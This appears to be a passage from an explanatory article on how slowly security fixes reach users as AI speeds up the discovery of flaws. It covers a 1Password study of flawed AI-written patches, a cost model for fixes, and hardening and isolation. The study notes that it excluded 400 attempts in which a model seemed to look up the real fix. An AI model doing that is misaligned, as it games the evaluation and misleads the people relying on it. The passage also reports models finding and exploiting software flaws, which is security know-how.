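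The organisations closed more instances than in any earlier year, but the total number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year. Abbasi, whose company sells automated patching and so benefits from this conclusion, concludes that adding more of the usual staff or tools can't close the gap. CPO Magazine points out that Verizon's data ends in October 2025, before the AI developments of 2026.

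The number of fixes has grown sharply since then. Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in November 2026 and more than 1,400 in October, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Because Microsoft bundles its fixes, users don't have ten times as many updates to install, but attackers have more flaws to choose from. In November, 535 of the flaws let an attacker gain extra control over a device. If a model could exploit only 1% of those, it would produce about five working exploits.

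### Phones, hospitals and substations

Phone owners depend on the manufacturer for security fixes. It may ship an Android fix before the fix's source code is public, but it may also leave phones unpatched after a supplier has released a fix, as happened with Mali graphics chips.

Updates reach medical and industrial equipment even more slowly. Agarwal lists the steps before a fix in an open-source component reaches a hospital or substation: the component's developers release a new version, the manufacturer builds it into the product and tests it for safety, and the operator waits for a maintenance window and sometimes a site visit. Formal testing can't begin without a supported release, and DCMTK and libIEC61850 both went weeks without one after their first public fixes.

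| Software | Time taken | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine, early 2026 | Median of 19 days to release | Public fix |
| Six critical flaws in Chrome 156 | 5 to 17 days to release | Report of the flaw |
| Windows devices on Autopatch, without hotpatching | 7 days to reach 90%, forced restart on day 11 | Release |
| Company systems with a known exploited flaw | 65% fixed after 28 days | CISA's listing |
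| Substation library | 76 days to release | First public fix |

The rows have different starting points, so they can't be ranked fairly. They still show that an attacker who needs a day or two to recognise a fix and build an exploit would finish before most of these updates reach users.

### Why a library can't update like a browser

Google writes Chrome, builds it and runs the service that updates it on users' machines. A library's developers control only the first step. Other programmers build the library into their own programs, and each has to adopt the new version, test it and release an update. Madhavapeddy, the cohttp maintainer, says OCaml and Docker don't have the "luxury" of copying Chrome because their developers "don't control the endpoints" where people use the software.

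Releasing the library more often may not help much. If a product maker takes six weeks to adopt each version, switching from monthly to weekly library releases cuts the average wait for a release from about 15 days to 3.5, but users still wait six more weeks for the product update. More frequent releases also give the product maker more versions to test.

Distributions have their own update channels, but their customers often choose them because the software changes slowly. A distribution that supports five old versions of a program may need five backports of the same fix. The surrounding code differs in each, so a fix that works in one version can fail or break something in another. Chrome's developers mostly avoid this by moving users to the newest version, although they keep a slower Extended Stable version for organisations that can't keep up with two-week releases.

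This year Google began moving all of Chrome's third-party components onto automatic pipelines that adopt the latest upstream versions. Other product makers with good automatic tests could do the same. They would get security fixes whether or not the fixes were labelled as such, but they would also get new bugs and any malicious code that got into a component.

### How far does AI speed up repair?

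Google provides the best evidence that AI can help repair software on a large scale. Its agents write several possible fixes for a Chrome flaw, a "critic" agent compares them, and other agents write tests before a developer reviews the result. AI now drafts fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. AI also found many of those bugs, so the total reflects discovery as well as repair. Google doesn't say how many drafts its developers rejected or rewrote, or how many fixes later turned out to be incomplete.

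A study by the software company 1Password gives the failure rate that Google leaves out, though for harder cases. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws, including Copy Fail and a flaw in Chrome. They chose only flaws that were disclosed between March and May 2026, so that the models wouldn't remember the real fixes, and whose fixes changed several files, functions or routes through the code. In Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Hoodlet argues that earlier studies overstated success because models had already seen the answers in training.

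Each model worked in three ways. It wrote a patch in one attempt, revised it using an automatic check, or explored the code freely. The researchers combined these with nine different prompts, some with wrong information about the cause or the right repair. With 20 attempts at each combination, the two models produced 6,480 patches for the six flaws. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the real fix.

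1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the remaining 6,080:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

Prompts with only correct information raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, while wrong information lowered it to 15%. A developer who misunderstands a flaw is therefore likely to get a bad patch back.

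Models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw. On the photograph site, this would mean adding the ownership check to the album page but not to the "print album" link. In other cases they blocked the attack they had been shown but left its cause in place. A flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for Java programs, let attackers send text that the program would run as code. The models often filtered out certain characters, but replacing the component that ran the text would have been safer. 1Password found such weaknesses in more than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw. By that measure, fewer than 31% of all the patches fixed it robustly.

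These figures don't establish a general success rate for AI repair, because the researchers tested only six flaws, deliberately chose difficult ones, and got results that varied greatly between them. The two models also did most of the grading. Both graded every patch, with the model that wrote it working in a fresh session, and people reviewed disagreements. After publication, critics told 1Password that its limits on cost and tools might have held the models back, and both AI companies have since released stronger models.

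The study is compatible with Google's results because Google's developers can discard bad drafts. Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, including automatic checks. If every attempt had an independent 26% chance of being clean, five attempts would produce at least one clean patch 78% of the time for less than $15, but someone would still have to identify it.

Attackers have an advantage in testing because they can check an exploit by running it. No single test can confirm that a patch is complete, since a patch that stops the known exploit may still leave another route open. When 1Password asked the AI companies for comment, Anthropic replied that writing patches had outpaced checking them. It recommended checks that run the program instead of only reading the code, with experts making the final decision.

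### Is repair now the bottleneck?

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, made this argument before the 1Password study came out. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing bugs. They divide the cost of an accepted fix into four parts: finding possible flaws (*C<sub>G</sub>*), confirming them (*C<sub>V</sub>*), preparing the repair (*C<sub>R</sub>*), and reviewing and releasing it (*C<sub>T</sub>*). If a search produces *N* reports and a share *π* of them are real, then

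cost per accepted fix = (*C<sub>G</sub>* + *C<sub>V</sub>* + *C<sub>R</sub>* + *C<sub>T</sub>*) / (*Nπ*).

Even if AI makes finding flaws almost effortless, the other three burdens remain, and they fall largely on maintainers. In one search of Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, of which 22 described vulnerabilities. Mozilla didn't publish how long the reports took to check, so Pesoli and colleagues assume between half an hour and two hours each. At that rate, checking them all would take 56 to 224 hours, or roughly 2.5 to 10 hours for each real vulnerability, before anyone prepared a fix.

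The argument fits projects with few staff. Agarwal notes that the maintainers of curl ended their reward programme in January 2026, after poor AI-written reports had pushed the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities from above 15% to below 5%. That drop raised the average number of reports a maintainer had to read to find one real flaw from fewer than seven to more than 20.

The formula fits large companies less well. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, and Chrome's and Microsoft's totals have also risen sharply. These companies already had paid developers, automatic tests and a working release process. For them, the slowest step is now often getting the update installed, which the formula leaves out.

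DCMTK and libIEC61850 are a different kind of counterexample. Their maintainers could start on the fixes within a day, but the delay came afterwards. The quick start was possible partly because the reports gave exact locations and explained the cause.

Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source software to pay for the checking themselves and to send maintainers a confirmed flaw with a test and a proposed patch. They would judge this work by accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time. The 1Password results suggest that the proposed patch is the riskiest of the three parts. A maintainer who has to find the route that somebody else's patch missed may save little time compared with writing a new one.

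### Protection that doesn't depend on winning

Some measures make flaws rarer or harder to exploit, so they help even when the update is late. Many of the worst browser flaws are memory errors. All five critical flaws in Chrome's update of 11 November were "use after free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most such errors. Xiao and colleagues consider rewriting important components in these languages a more durable solution than faster patching.

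Rewriting is slow, and most of Chrome is still in C++, which isn't memory-safe. Google's developers also have to learn a new language and connect the new code to the old. Google is starting with the parts that have had the most bugs, such as those that read images and fonts, and hopes AI will speed up the work. A memory-safe language wouldn't have stopped the cohttp flaw, since cohttp is written in OCaml, which is already memory-safe, and it wouldn't add the missing ownership check to the photograph site.

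Hardening leaves the old code in place but makes its errors harder to exploit. Google is introducing a protection called MiracleObject, which it hopes will neutralise up to 90% of use-after-free flaws in one important part of Chrome's graphics code. The protection reduces speed somewhat. Google expects such protections to bring diminishing gains within a few years.

There is some evidence that hardening stops AI models too. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla's engineers read the records of a model's search for Firefox flaws and saw it repeatedly try one method of escaping the browser's restrictions. Every attempt failed because an earlier change to Firefox had blocked that method. But Shehada and Qian's 17 exploits worked with Android's normal defences on, and Mythos Preview got past the Windows kernel's defences.

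More fixes can also cancel out the benefit of hardening. Suppose hardening cuts the chance of exploiting any one fix from 40% to 4%. With five fixes to try, an attacker's chance of at least one success falls from 92% to 18%. With 50 fixes, it is back up to 87%, and Chrome 156 alone had 353. Most of those wouldn't suit any given attack, but hardening still works best when fewer new bugs are introduced. Google now has AI check every code change before developers merge it, and says this kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of Chrome in May.

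Temporary mitigations work faster, because an administrator can often apply one on the day of the announcement. The usual method is to turn off the vulnerable feature, which also stops anything that depends on it, such as IPsec connections in the case of Dirty Frag. Antivirus makers can also release rules that recognise an attack, and Microsoft shares information with them so that their protections are ready when its updates come out. These rules disrupt users little, but they may miss a new exploit for the same flaw. Administrators can only apply a mitigation if they know about the flaw, so most of them can't do so when the fix is silent.

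Isolation limits the damage from flaws nobody has announced. Microsoft (2026) recommends connecting fewer systems to the internet and dividing networks into segments, so that an intruder on one machine can't easily reach the rest. It now considers fast detection and containment as important as fast patching. Dividing a network this way takes skilled staff and makes it harder to share data between segments. The vulnerable machine also stays open to anyone already in its segment.

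For a hospital with a purchased imaging system, isolation may be the only protection available for months. Agarwal argues that the hospital can realistically only contain the risk and press its supplier for an update, and that it should put one person in charge and set a date for a decision. The hospital can restrict a scanner's connections but can't cut it off completely, because the scanner has to send images to doctors.
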